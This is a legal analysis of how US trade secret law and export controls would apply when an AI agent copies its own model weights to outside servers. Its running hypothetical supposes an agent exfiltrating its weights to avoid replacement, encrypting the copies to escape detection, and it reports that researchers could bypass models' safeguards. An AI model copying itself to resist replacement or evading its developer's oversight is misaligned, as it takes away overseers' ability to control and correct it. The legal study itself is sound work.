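Congress made trade secret theft a federal crime in 1996, twenty years before the DTSA allowed owners to sue under federal law. The U.S. Code defines two offences, theft of trade secrets in section 1832 and economic espionage in section 1831. Both cover many more acts than the civil definition does. Besides stealing a secret, it is a crime to copy, duplicate, download, upload, replicate, transmit or send one without authorisation, provided the other elements of the offence are present. It is also a crime to receive or possess a secret that one knows to be stolen, and to attempt or conspire to commit any of these acts.

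The conduct involved in self-exfiltration fits these words well. The agent in the running case copied, uploaded, replicated and transmitted the weights, so a prosecutor wouldn't have to argue about what counts as acquisition or disclosure. But both offences apply to "whoever" commits them, and the Dictionary Act gives "whoever" the same meaning as "person". Both also require particular states of mind.

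For theft of trade secrets, the defendant must:

- act knowingly;
- intend to convert the secret to the economic benefit of someone other than its owner; and
- intend to injure an owner of the secret, or know that the offence will do so.

The secret must also relate to a product or service used in, or intended for, interstate or foreign commerce, as the weights of a commercial model do. An individual can be imprisoned for up to ten years. An organisation can be fined up to the greater of $5 million or three times the secret's value to it. For model weights, that value would include the research costs the organisation had avoided, so the maximum fine could be far more than $5 million.

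Economic espionage carries up to fifteen years in prison. The defendant must act knowingly and must intend or know that the offence will benefit a foreign government, foreign instrumentality or foreign agent. The prosecution need not also prove that the defendant intended or knew that the offence would injure the owner. The Department of Justice's *18 U.S.C. § 1832 Element Four*, an archived page of guidance for prosecutors, notes that the benefit need not be economic.

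Ding's case tested both states of mind, because the indictment charged both offences for each of seven categories of secret. In closing arguments, Bloomberg Law reported, his lawyer told the jury that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents. Even if that was true, it was not a complete defence, because section 1832 covers unauthorised copying and uploading by someone with the required intent. The jury convicted him in January 2026.

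According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the trial evidence included Ding's claim to investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In June, Judge Vince Chhabria denied Ding an acquittal or a new trial on the theft counts, finding "overwhelming evidence" that he had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, the company he was forming in China (quoted in MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial*, 2026). A thief who takes a secret for his own business therefore satisfies section 1832, because the intended beneficiary must be someone other than the owner but can be the defendant.

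The espionage counts failed for lack of proof of intent. Chhabria had earlier refused to dismiss them because section 1831 doesn't require a foreign government to have sponsored or coordinated the theft, according to Courthouse News. The federal appeals court in New York reached the same conclusion in *U.S. v. Zheng* (2024), in an opinion by Judge Nardini, and found enough evidence there of an intent to benefit a foreign government or instrumentality. But prosecutors still have to prove that intent, and Chhabria wanted proof that Ding had it at the time of the copying. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of Chinese economic espionage charges* reports his view that it was a "real stretch" to find that Ding had this intent when he uploaded the files.

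MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge's reasons for throwing out the economic espionage counts on 20 August. The judge saw no sign that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding meant to give secrets to anyone in the government. By late 2023 Ding had come to intend to make money from the Chinese government, but the uploads at issue had ended in the spring.

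On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to Miller (2026) in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. By 19 October, Ding was appealing. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported that day that the State Department had sanctioned his business network.

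### Whether self-preservation is a criminal motive

If a court treated the agent's notes as evidence of intent and ignored that the agent isn't a person, the result would depend on why the agent copied itself.

If the agent wrote that it was making a spare copy in case a server failed during the maintenance job, the copy was meant to benefit the developer, which owns the secret. Section 1832 requires an intent to benefit someone other than the owner, so this intent doesn't satisfy it. A human technician who made an unauthorised backup for the same reason wouldn't be guilty of the offence either.

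If the agent wrote that it wanted to avoid being replaced, the intended beneficiary was the agent itself. Ding's conviction shows that a defendant can be the beneficiary, but according to Department of Justice guidance, someone who doesn't intend anyone to gain economically can't be prosecuted under section 1832. Continued existence is not an economic benefit in any ordinary sense, especially for something that can't own money. A prosecutor could reply that a running model consumes valuable computing power, but that is a cost to whoever supplies it, and it would be strained to call it a profit for the agent.

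The prosecutor's case would be strongest if the agent planned to earn money, for example by selling programming work from the new server to pay the rent. That would be a commercial use of the secret and would probably injure the developer, whose own product would face competition from a stolen copy. Even so, "anyone other than the owner" most naturally means a person who could receive the benefit. The host would receive rent, but it would charge the same amount to store unrelated data, so the payment is for the server and not for the secret.

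Proving that the agent intended or knew that the copying would injure its developer is a separate difficulty. The agent's notes may record that the developer would object to the copy without recording that it would do any harm. If the agent encrypted the files and expected nobody to find them, its notes might even suggest that it expected no harm.

Section 1832 has the same gaps when a person does the copying. An employee might copy a model's weights because the company is about to delete the model and the employee believes it deserves to survive. The employee is a person and has broken a duty of secrecy, so the company can sue under the DTSA. But if the employee didn't want anyone to profit, section 1832 doesn't apply. The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024) summarises the offence as requiring the thief to be aware of injuring the owner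 to the benefit of someone else. Congress wrote the section for people who steal to compete, sell or get hired, and it doesn't cover an act of rescue, whether by a person or by the model itself.

Section 1831 covers military and political benefits, but it does not automatically apply when the server belongs to a sanctioned foreign firm. Such a firm is a "foreign instrumentality" only if a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors, commands, manages or dominates it, and a private company can be on an export blacklist without meeting that test. If the agent picked the server because it was cheap and available, that choice is not evidence that it knew the copying would help a government. After Ding's acquittal on the espionage counts, a prosecutor would need stronger evidence than the server's location.

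If a person had ordered the copying, the court would look at that person's own intent instead.

### Copies that leave the country

The trade secret chapter can still apply if the server is in Frankfurt rather than Virginia. Section 1837 extends it to conduct abroad if the offender is a US citizen, a permanent resident or an organisation formed under US law, or if someone committed "an act in furtherance of the offense" in the United States.

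In *Motorola*, the Seventh Circuit became the first federal appeals court to hold that these rules apply to private lawsuits as well as prosecutions. Hytera, a Chinese company, had sold two-way radios containing Motorola's stolen trade secrets around the world. Its acts in the United States included advertising the radios at trade shows. The court treated that marketing as a use of the secrets in the United States and allowed Motorola to recover for Hytera's worldwide sales. The domestic act doesn't have to be a complete misappropriation or cause the particular foreign sales for which the owner seeks damages. The court borrowed this approach from conspiracy law, where a lawful act can further an unlawful plan.

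Transnational Litigation Blog's *Seventh Circuit Explores Copyright and Trade Secret Extraterritoriality* calls the court's view of "use" expansive. Clifner (2026), in *Hyter-ritoriality*, argues more fundamentally that the court mistakenly gave "offense" and "misappropriation" the same meaning, and that "offense" should refer to improper acquisition. On his reading, an American trade show would be a poor basis for worldwide damages if the thief had acquired the secret abroad. The Seventh Circuit's decision binds only federal courts in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, though district courts in New York, California and North Carolina had already approved the trial judge's similar reasoning.

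The disagreement hardly matters for an employee who sends weights to Frankfurt from the developer's US storage. The employee reads the files and begins the transfer in the United States, which should satisfy even the narrower view. If the employee is a US citizen, section 1837 doesn't require a domestic act.

The agent's transfer also begins in the United States, but it must further an offence. Section 1837 extends the reach of the trade secret chapter but doesn't make the agent an offender. A German host that later decides to exploit the weights could be an offender. Even then, the agent's transfer might not count as the necessary domestic act, because *Motorola* quotes an earlier decision for the point that an act done before the operation is under way doesn't further it. The developer would need to find something the host did in the United States as part of its own scheme, such as advertising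 a service built on the weights.

The location of the original files can also matter. Motorola lost its claim to copyright damages on foreign sales because it couldn't show that the thieves had downloaded its code from a server in Illinois rather than from a mirrored copy abroad. Trade secret law applies more broadly, since any domestic act in furtherance of the misappropriation is enough. But if an agent copies weights from the developer's data centre in Ireland to a server in Frankfurt, and a foreign company then exploits them entirely outside the United States, the developer may have no domestic act to rely on.

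### The variants compared

In the table, "only by attribution" means a court would have to treat the agent's act as the developer's own act. The last column covers only section 1832.

| Variant | Did a person act? | Is it another's secret? | Acquisition, disclosure or use? | Improper means or breach of duty? | Intent to give someone other than the owner an economic benefit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
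| Agent copies its developer's weights to Virginia or Frankfurt; the host can't read them | Only by attribution | Not if the act is the developer's | Doubtful | Doubtful | No |
| Same, but the host's staff can read them | Only by attribution | Not if the act is the developer's | Probably disclosure | Doubtful | No |
| Agent copies its developer's weights to a sanctioned foreign firm | Only by attribution | Not if the act is the developer's | Disclosure if the firm can read them | Doubtful | No |
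| Agent posts its developer's weights publicly | Only by attribution | Not if the act is the developer's | Disclosure | Doubtful | No |
| Agent copies a customer's weights to an outside server | Only by attribution | Yes | Disclosure if the host can read them | Yes, the developer's duty to the customer | No sign of it |
| Agent breaks into an unrelated company and takes its weights | Only by attribution, until staff knowingly use them | Yes | Acquisition | Yes | Depends on what the staff intend |
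| Employee takes the weights to start a rival company | Yes | Yes | Acquisition | Yes | Yes |
| Employee takes the weights to save the model from deletion | Yes | Yes | Acquisition | Yes | No |

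## Which export controls have applied to model weights, and when

Export controls can apply to a transfer of weights even if the owner doesn't object. Whether they apply depends on what was sent, where it went, who received it and what the recipient will do with it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. It added some weights to its control list in January 2025, then announced four months later that it wouldn't enforce the listing. In June 2026, the department restricted two families of Anthropic models for 18 days.

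### How the Export Administration Regulations work

An exporter first has to find out whether the EAR cover an item. They cover almost everything inside the United States. They also cover US-origin goods, software and technology anywhere in the world, and some foreign products made with controlled US technology or equipment. They don't cover published information, so they don't stop anyone from sending the weights of an open-weight model abroad.

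The next step is to look for the item on the Commerce Control List. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), such as 4E091. The 4 stands for computers and the E for technology; a D would mean software. An entry also gives the reasons for control, such as regional stability or anti-terrorism, which determine the destinations for which an export needs a licence. An item that is subject to the EAR but not on the list is classified as EAR99. Most ordinary commercial goods are EAR99, and companies can usually export them without a licence.

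An EAR99 item may still need a licence if the destination is under embargo, if the recipient is on the Entity List (a blacklist of foreign companies and institutions), or if the exporter knows that the recipient will use the item for weapons of mass destruction or foreign military intelligence. Part 744 of the EAR contains the rules on recipients and uses, which lawyers call catch-all controls because they can apply to items that no list names. An exporter could usually send the unlisted weights of a modest private model to a German university without a licence, but would need one to send the same files to a company on the Entity List.

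BIS can also send a single company an "is-informed" letter, which tells it that it needs a licence for specified exports. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the government doesn't publish these letters. It has used them fairly regularly to stop US companies from selling chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers, often before issuing a broader public rule.

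### What ECCN 4E091 covers

The first export control written for model weights appeared on 15 January 2025, as part of a much larger rule about AI chips usually called the AI diffusion rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains why the agency wanted to control weights as well as chips. An adversary can often find or reconstruct a model's design and supporting code, but can't produce the weights without thousands of advanced chips. Weights are also easy to copy, so if an adversary obtained them even once, stopping their spread would be difficult.

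ECCN 4E091 covers the parameters of an AI model trained with 10²⁶ or more mathematical operations. "Parameters" means any value the model learned in training. The count includes operations used in the original training and any later training, such as fine-tuning, but not those used to collect and prepare the data.

The rule includes a worked example for a simple network. Each piece of training data takes about two operations per parameter in the forward direction and four in the backward direction, so training a model with N parameters on D pieces of data takes about 6ND operations. By that formula, a model with a trillion parameters would cross the threshold after about 17 trillion pieces of data.

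Another provision stops a developer from using distillation to avoid the threshold. If more than a tenth of the training operations use unpublished data generated by a single model, the developer must also count the operations that generated the data. If that model's weights are also unpublished, the developer must add the operations used to train it. A small model distilled from a large unpublished one could therefore fall under 4E091.

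One of the two exclusions from entry 4E091 covers published weights and most models derived from them. An open model that a company trains further stays outside 4E091 unless the extra training uses more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the operations needed to match the best open model, whichever is higher.

The other exclusion changes the threshold as open models and training methods improve. A closed model is not controlled if its developer trained it with fewer operations than would be needed to match the best open model's capability using the most efficient published methods. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model weaker than one they could download. A developer could classify its own model using government guidance or technical opinions, or ask BIS to do it.

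This exclusion doesn't quite match its purpose, because it compares amounts of computing rather than the models' abilities. A developer with secret, unusually efficient training methods could build a closed model that is better than any open one but still falls below the threshold. BIS recognised that closed developers had such methods, so the gap was foreseeable.

The threshold also rises as open models improve. When BIS wrote the rule, it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. By July 2026, according to *Sovereign by necessity?*, the Chinese company Moonshot AI had announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and planned to release its full weights that month. In a joint assessment by British and US government institutes, K3 scored 32% on a test of writing software exploits, up from 24% for the previous best open model. Leading closed models remained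 well ahead. If a model like K3 were published, 4E091 would cover fewer models, though it would probably still cover the most advanced US ones.

### Where the rule let controlled weights go

The rule required a licence to send 4E091 weights to any country. In practice, it divided the world into roughly three parts. The most favoured destinations were the United States and 18 others:

- Australia, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan
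- Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom
- Canada

Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, were at the other extreme, and all other destinations fell in between. BIS would presume refusal if the recipient or its ultimate parent company had its headquarters outside the favoured destinations, and approval for the favoured destinations themselves.

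The only licence exception, Artificial Intelligence Authorization, allowed a developer to send weights without a licence to a company headquartered in a favoured destination, including that company's facilities elsewhere, as long as they weren't in Macau or an embargoed country. The facility also had to meet detailed security conditions. A French company whose facility met them could have kept a copy in Brazil without a licence, but a Brazilian company would have needed a licence to keep one in France.

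The control extended to weights trained abroad if the foreign developer had used certain advanced chips subject to the EAR. Further training on other equipment wouldn't remove those weights from US jurisdiction. BIS also warned US cloud providers about training a controlled model for the American subsidiary of a company from outside the favoured group, because the subsidiary might send the weights to its parent and the provider could then have helped to break the rules.

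The rule added no restriction on using a model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets another program send the model requests and receive answers. It also exempted most foreign staff. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States normally counts as a deemed export, but companies headquartered in the United States or another favoured destination needed no licence for their permanent, regular employees.

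### The conditions for guarding weights against theft

The security conditions are the part of the rule most closely related to self-exfiltration. A facility holding controlled weights under the exception had to meet a demanding US government security standard, and an outside assessor had to confirm this every year. The facility needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an alarm system with a 15-minute response time, and its main server areas could not have windows. Staff with unescorted access had to pass checks, and the operator needed a programme against insider threats.

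More specific conditions covered the weights. The operator had to keep them on dedicated devices that no other organisation used. It had to review every interface that gave direct or indirect access to them, then set and enforce a limit on how fast information could leave through those interfaces. If that limit would let someone extract the weights within six months, the operator could allow access only through a narrow, carefully reviewed API.

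These are good defences against an AI agent as well as a human thief, since an agent can't quickly copy a very large file through a connection restricted to a low speed. But BIS designed the conditions for overseas storage and for data centres seeking special export privileges. The rule didn't require a developer to meet any of them if it kept its weights in the United States and didn't seek such privileges, so the storage in the running case could have been much less secure than the rule required of a data centre in Brazil.

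### An announced rescission that left the rule in place

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it and until 15 January 2026 to meet its conditions for guarding weights. On 13 May 2025, two days before the main deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Under Secretary of Commerce Kessler instructed BIS staff not to enforce it in the meantime (Reed Smith, 2025), so the listing of weights was never enforced in the ordinary way.

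The announcement didn't remove 4E091 from the Code of Federal Regulations, though many people describe the rule as rescinded. Removing it requires a formal notice in the Federal Register. Baker McKenzie noted at the time that BIS planned to publish one, followed by a replacement rule, but gave no date for the replacement.

The Commerce Department later confirmed this position to the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress. According to GAO, the department said it had only begun rescinding the rule, which would stay in the code until it had finished. The Senate printed the opinion on 18 May 2026, according to congress.wiki's *Record* (2026). On 21 July 2026, the online Federal Register entry for the Bureau of Industry and Security's original rule still linked to a planned rule called "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion".

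Unless BIS has since published that notice, 4E091 is still formally in force. The weights of a model above its threshold are therefore classified under 4E091, not EAR99, and sending them abroad requires a licence or a valid exception. An exporter with neither would be relying on the agency's promise not to enforce the rule.

Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO in November 2025 whether the announcement was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress before they take effect. According to Pillsbury, GAO said it couldn't review the planned rescission because it wasn't yet final, but found that the instruction not to enforce was already a rule and that BIS hadn't submitted it.

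This finding doesn't oblige BIS to start enforcing 4E091, because GAO can't give the agency orders and the Act largely keeps courts out of such disputes. But in the Senate, printing such an opinion normally allows members to seek a fast-track vote to disapprove the rule. Disapproval would need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

Felice Laird, a consultant and former Commerce Department official, would still advise companies "to comply with the rules as they are published", according to Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say* (2025). That is sensible advice for a planned export. The present administration is very unlikely to punish anyone under a rule it has disowned, but the usual time limit for federal civil penalties is five years, so a later administration could pursue transfers made now. The exporter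 would have a strong argument that punishing it for relying on the government's public promise is unfair. That argument doesn't fit an accidental transfer, because the developer didn't decide to send the weights in reliance on the promise.

The administration has struggled to decide what should replace the rule. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that a draft appeared on a White House regulatory review site on 26 February 2026 and was later withdrawn. An official said it had only been a draft, and the Commerce Department said it would not return to the old framework.

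The catch-all controls remained in force throughout and, unlike 4E091, have no computing threshold. On the day BIS announced the rescission, it also published a policy statement emphasising these controls for chips and other goods used to train AI models, according to Reed Smith.

### The letters of June 2026

Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick imposed the next control on a model without a public rule, through an is-informed letter to Anthropic that he signed on 12 June 2026. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or re-exporting its Mythos and Fable models, or transferring them within a foreign country. The requirement applied to every foreign person in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

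According to public reports cited by Mayer Brown, another US company had told senior officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards, which might let users find unknown software flaws and write working code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that the reported weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models had them too, according to Just Security.

The letter concerned foreign users, but Anthropic couldn't quickly separate them from American ones, so it switched off the models for everyone.

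Two weeks later, in a letter of 26 June, Lutnick granted the first exemptions from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. They covered "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, but didn't extend to Fable 5. Anthropic said the government had approved Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Anthropic was under an order, but Mayer Brown reports that another developer said, also on 26 June, that it was releasing new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request.

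A third letter, on 30 June, withdrew the licence requirement, leaving no letter-based control on Mythos or Fable. The episode showed that the government could impose such a control overnight on a named developer without publishing it, and that the developer might have no practical way to comply except by switching off its model.

### The two legal grounds

Commerce relied on two powers. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR allows BIS to require a licence for specific exports when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

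Both powers exist, but it is doubtful that they extend this far. The military-intelligence provision covers particular countries, but Commerce used it to require a licence for Canadians and Germans as well. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

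The government could reply that a control limited to China might achieve little, because a Chinese intelligence service could use an account opened in Canada. That is a reasonable argument for some controls outside China, but a weaker one for stopping Anthropic's own foreign engineers from working on the models. The letter of 26 June soon exempted those engineers from the requirement for Mythos 5.

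Some observers suspected that the government was targeting Anthropic rather than the risk. Just Security notes that the Department of War had designated the company a supply chain risk in February and that it was unclear why other developers had received no similar order. This suspicion doesn't show the letter was unlawful, though it would be more serious if comparable models had the same weaknesses.

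### Whether a model is an item and access is an export

The letter went further than 4E091 by controlling the models themselves as well as their weights, and by treating a foreign person's use of a model through an API as a release of controlled technology.

Under the 2018 statute, "technology" means information necessary to develop, produce or use something else. The EAR say "required" instead of "necessary". Mayer Brown objects that the letter never identified what the something else was. A blueprint for a controlled engine is technology for producing the engine, but it isn't obvious what Fable 5 is technology for. A general-purpose model may help with millions of tasks without being required for any of them.

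The government could argue that the EAR's definition of technology already includes the word "models", although Mayer Brown traces that wording back to at least 1996, when its drafters can't have had systems like Fable in mind. A better argument would focus on what the model can produce. Another entry on the control list, 4E001.c, covers technology for developing intrusion software, with exclusions for disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to cyber incidents. If a model gives a foreign user controlled instructions for building such software, the government could plausibly argue that somebody has released technology. But that would support controlling certain answers, not every conversation with the model.

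The objection about access is stronger. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software on a remote server isn't an export if the user doesn't receive the software's source code or controlled technology. Companies have relied on those opinions for years, and according to Mayer Brown, the opinions were still on the BIS website in June 2026. The diffusion rule likewise controlled where weights were stored but not their use through an API. The National Law Review concluded from the announcements of May 2025 that once the rule was gone, no US export control would restrict renting out computing power over the cloud.

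Critics also point to the Remote Access Security Act, a bill pending in Congress in June 2026 that would amend the 2018 statute to let BIS regulate remote access to items subject to the EAR. Mayer Brown argues that Congress wouldn't need the bill if BIS already had this power. The argument has some merit, but courts are cautious about drawing conclusions from a bill that hasn't passed, since legislators sometimes propose laws to settle a doubt or confirm an existing power. The agency's own opinions are better evidence that it lacks this power.

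Neither objection helps much when the weights themselves leave the country, because the recipient then doesn't need remote access. BIS had already treated weights as controllable technology in 4E091, so a copy sent to a foreign company is a more conventional subject for export control than a foreign user's chat. The most disputed part of the June letter is therefore the least relevant to self-exfiltration.

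### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American litigation technology start-up, sued the government on 23 June 2026 in the federal court in Washington. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reported that the company used Anthropic's models. Legion had employees in Canada, so restoring access only for Americans might not have solved its problem.

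Legion said in its complaint that it had a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, which was integral to its product (quoted in MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026). It argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under the Export Control Reform Act. Legion asked the judge to vacate the order and signalled that it would also seek an injunction against enforcement, according to The Next Web (2026).

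Legion probably had to frame its case this way. The 2018 statute exempts export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which people usually challenge federal agencies, so a company can't simply argue that Commerce failed to give adequate reasons or invite public comment. It has to show something more serious, such as a constitutional violation or an action entirely outside the agency's authority. Legion's best argument is probably that Congress never gave BIS power over remote access.

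The government withdrew the licence requirement a week after Legion sued. That would normally make a request to vacate the order moot, because there is nothing left to vacate. Legion could answer that the government might send another letter, and courts sometimes continue with a case when a defendant has stopped the disputed conduct but could easily resume it. If the court dismisses the case as moot, it won't rule on the government's theory, and other developers won't know whether a similar letter would be lawful.

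Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead identify the technical features that worry it and publish a temporary listing in the 0Y521 series, which exists for items that have no suitable entry yet. Developers could then check their models against a common standard. This would be a much clearer way to control weights than private letters to individual companies, though it wouldn't settle whether BIS can regulate remote access.

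### What was controlled, by date

The table covers the unpublished weights of an advanced US model. Throughout the period, the EAR also restricted exports to embargoed destinations and blacklisted recipients, and exports for prohibited uses.

| Date | Control specific to weights or models | Practical position |
|---|---|---|
| Before 13 January 2025 | None; unlisted weights were generally EAR99 | A licence was usually unnecessary for an ordinary recipient in a country such as Germany |
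| 13 January to 12 May 2025 | 4E091 in effect | Companies did not yet have to comply |
| 13 May 2025 | 4E091 still in the code | BIS announced that it would rescind the diffusion rule and not enforce it |
| 15 May 2025 | Main compliance date for 4E091 | No enforcement |
| 15 January 2026 | Compliance date for the conditions on guarding weights | No enforcement |
| 12 June 2026 | 4E091 on paper; letter covering Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models | Anthropic needed a licence for any foreign person; the letter did not bind other developers |
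| 26 June 2026 | Same, with exemptions for Mythos 5 | Trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees could use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June 2026 | Letter requirement withdrawn; 4E091 on paper | No licence requirement under the letter for Mythos or Fable |
| 21 July 2026 | Formal rescission of the diffusion rule still listed as planned | Non-enforcement policy for 4E091 |

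## Whether the transfer was an export that needed a licence

Copying the weights to an ordinary company's server in Frankfurt in December 2026 was probably an export that needed no licence. On 20 June 2026, the same transfer would have needed a licence if the weights were from Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models. A transfer to a blacklisted host would have needed one on either date.

Whether a December transfer needed a licence depends on a recent rule change. On 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the AI diffusion rule. It also removed ECCN 4E091, the listing for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

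### What kind of item the weights are

Weights aren't physical goods, so the EAR apply to them only if they are software or technology. A note to section 734.3, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, excludes most information that doesn't meet the definition of technology. A developer could argue that weights are a huge table of numbers, and so neither technology nor software.

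Weights fit the EAR's definition of technology better than its definition of software. Technology includes information needed to use something else, and nobody can run a model without its weights. Software is a collection of programs, and a program is a sequence of instructions for a computer, whereas weights are numbers that a program reads while it runs. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that access to the weights is probably a release of technology, because the weights and the model's architecture together make up the entire working model. Alan Rozenshtein, writing in Lawfare, calls the weights "the actual technology item itself".

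BIS also treated weights as technology when it wrote 4E091. Removing that entry took weights off the control list, but they are still technology, so they are probably now classified as EAR99.

Weights might also fall under a stricter control because of the information the model can produce. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes tests of models from four leading US developers. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled military data for at least one category of weapon. A prosecutor could argue that anyone who sends such a model's weights abroad also sends that information.

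A court would probably be reluctant to accept this argument. The weights don't contain a missile design the way a blueprint does, since someone has to ask the model the right questions and it may answer wrongly. The argument would be much stronger if the developer had trained the model on a weapons manufacturer's confidential files.

### Whether a transfer that nobody authorised is an export

Section 734.13 defines an export as "an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States", in any manner. The definition doesn't require permission, knowledge or a purpose, and it doesn't mention a person. By contrast, the same section's provision on spacecraft covers certain transfers "by a person in the United States". An agent's lack of legal personality therefore doesn't prevent the copy in Frankfurt from being an export, although it is a serious obstacle to a trade secret claim.

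The transfer can be an export even if nobody in Frankfurt opens the files. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised its definitions in 2016, a commenter suggested adding the word "release" after "actual shipment". BIS declined because release is a separate concept, according to its *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016). Under trade secret law, by contrast, it matters a good deal whether the host's staff can read the copy.

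Ownership of the weights also makes no difference. Section 734.3 covers all items in the United States, so the answer is the same in the version of the running case where a customer owns them.

BIS's guidance on theft treats unauthorised transfers as covered by export controls. This weakens a developer's possible objection that the controls regulate what people decide to send, and that nobody decided to send the weights. Under the guidance, if someone hacks into a database and transfers controlled technology out of it, the hacker is responsible for the release, not the unwitting victim. BIS compares this to physical goods, where a company that exports an item doesn't cause a third person's later re-export of it. *Get Ready Here They Come*, a law-firm commentary on the 2016 changes, gives the same interpretation of the guidance.

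Section 734.15(b) makes that guidance a rule. Anyone who causes a release of technology, by using a password or otherwise, needs whatever authorisation an export to the recipient would require. The theft is therefore regulated, and the thief is the person who lacked authorisation.

This reasoning covers a dishonest employee as well as an intruder, because the guidance also mentions a person who simply uses a password. If one of the developer's engineers logs in normally and sends controlled weights to a private server in Frankfurt, the engineer has caused the release. The developer is a victim unless it was involved. BIS says the company would also be liable if, for example, it conspired with the person who took the data.

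The State Department controls military technology under separate rules. According to Steptoe's *Inside DDTC's New Definitions of Export, Re-export, Retransfer*, the department accepted in 2016 that theoretical access to technical data isn't a release, but reaffirmed that any actual release to a foreign person is a "controlled event" and warned companies not to rely on BIS's guidance to interpret its rules. A developer that builds models for weapons programmes therefore can't assume that what BIS wrote about hackers protects it.

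BIS's guidance doesn't fit the agent in the running case very well. The agent used a credential, as the engineer did, but the guidance contrasts the company that stored the technology with a "third person" who took it. The developer put the agent to work on the developer's own systems, so the agent is hardly a third person. If a court treated the agent like the hacker anyway, the transfer would still be an export, but nobody would be responsible for it.

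It makes more sense to say first that the weights left the developer's systems and then decide who is liable. The guidance fits much better if an outsider tricked the agent into sending the weights, because then the outsider caused the release.

An agent may make more than one copy, and the rules apply to US-origin technology wherever it goes. Moving the weights from Germany to India is a re-export under section 734.14. If the German host passes the files to another German company, that is an in-country transfer under section 734.16. Each move needs its own analysis, because a permitted transfer to Frankfurt may be followed by a prohibited one. Sending a copy back to the United States isn't a re-export, as BIS confirmed in 2016.

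### Copies that stay in the United States

A copy sent only to Virginia hasn't left the country, so it can be an export only if it leads to a deemed export, which is the release of technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. Citizens and lawful permanent residents aren't foreign persons. If an Indian citizen working for the host on a temporary visa inspects the weights, the law treats the release as an export to India. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) gives the example of an American who shares controlled biological information with a Canadian in a Manhattan office, which counts as an export to Canada.

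A foreign person's ability to open the files isn't enough for a deemed export. Under section 734.15, an inspection has to reveal the technology to that person, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained in 2016 that potential access doesn't do this. Some commenters wanted the text to specify actual access, but BIS thought the point was already clear. The host's access logs are therefore important evidence. If nobody opened the folder, there was no deemed export, even if foreign engineers had the password.

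It is less clear what inspecting weights would involve. Someone who opens the file sees billions of numbers and learns almost nothing, while an engineer who loads the weights and runs the model gets their full benefit without understanding the numbers. A court would probably treat running the model as a release, but the engineer could reasonably argue that it does not "reveal" what the weights contain.

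Whether weights are technology or software matters because section 734.13 excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer executes, from deemed exports. If weights are software, they are closer to object code than to source code, because people can't read them. The engineer in Virginia could then run the model without causing a deemed export. Sending the weights to Frankfurt would still be an export, because sending software out of the country is an export whatever form it takes.

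### Weights posted in public

Published technology is not subject to the EAR. Under section 734.7, unclassified technology is published when it has been "made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination", for example by posting it on a public website.

In 2016, a commenter said this definition didn't seem to address information posted by someone other than its rightful owner. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) agreed, but added only that other laws and regulations dealt with such cases. Another commenter called internet posting a loophole, because a site may be obscure and the definition sets no minimum time online. BIS still confirmed that published technology isn't subject to the EAR.

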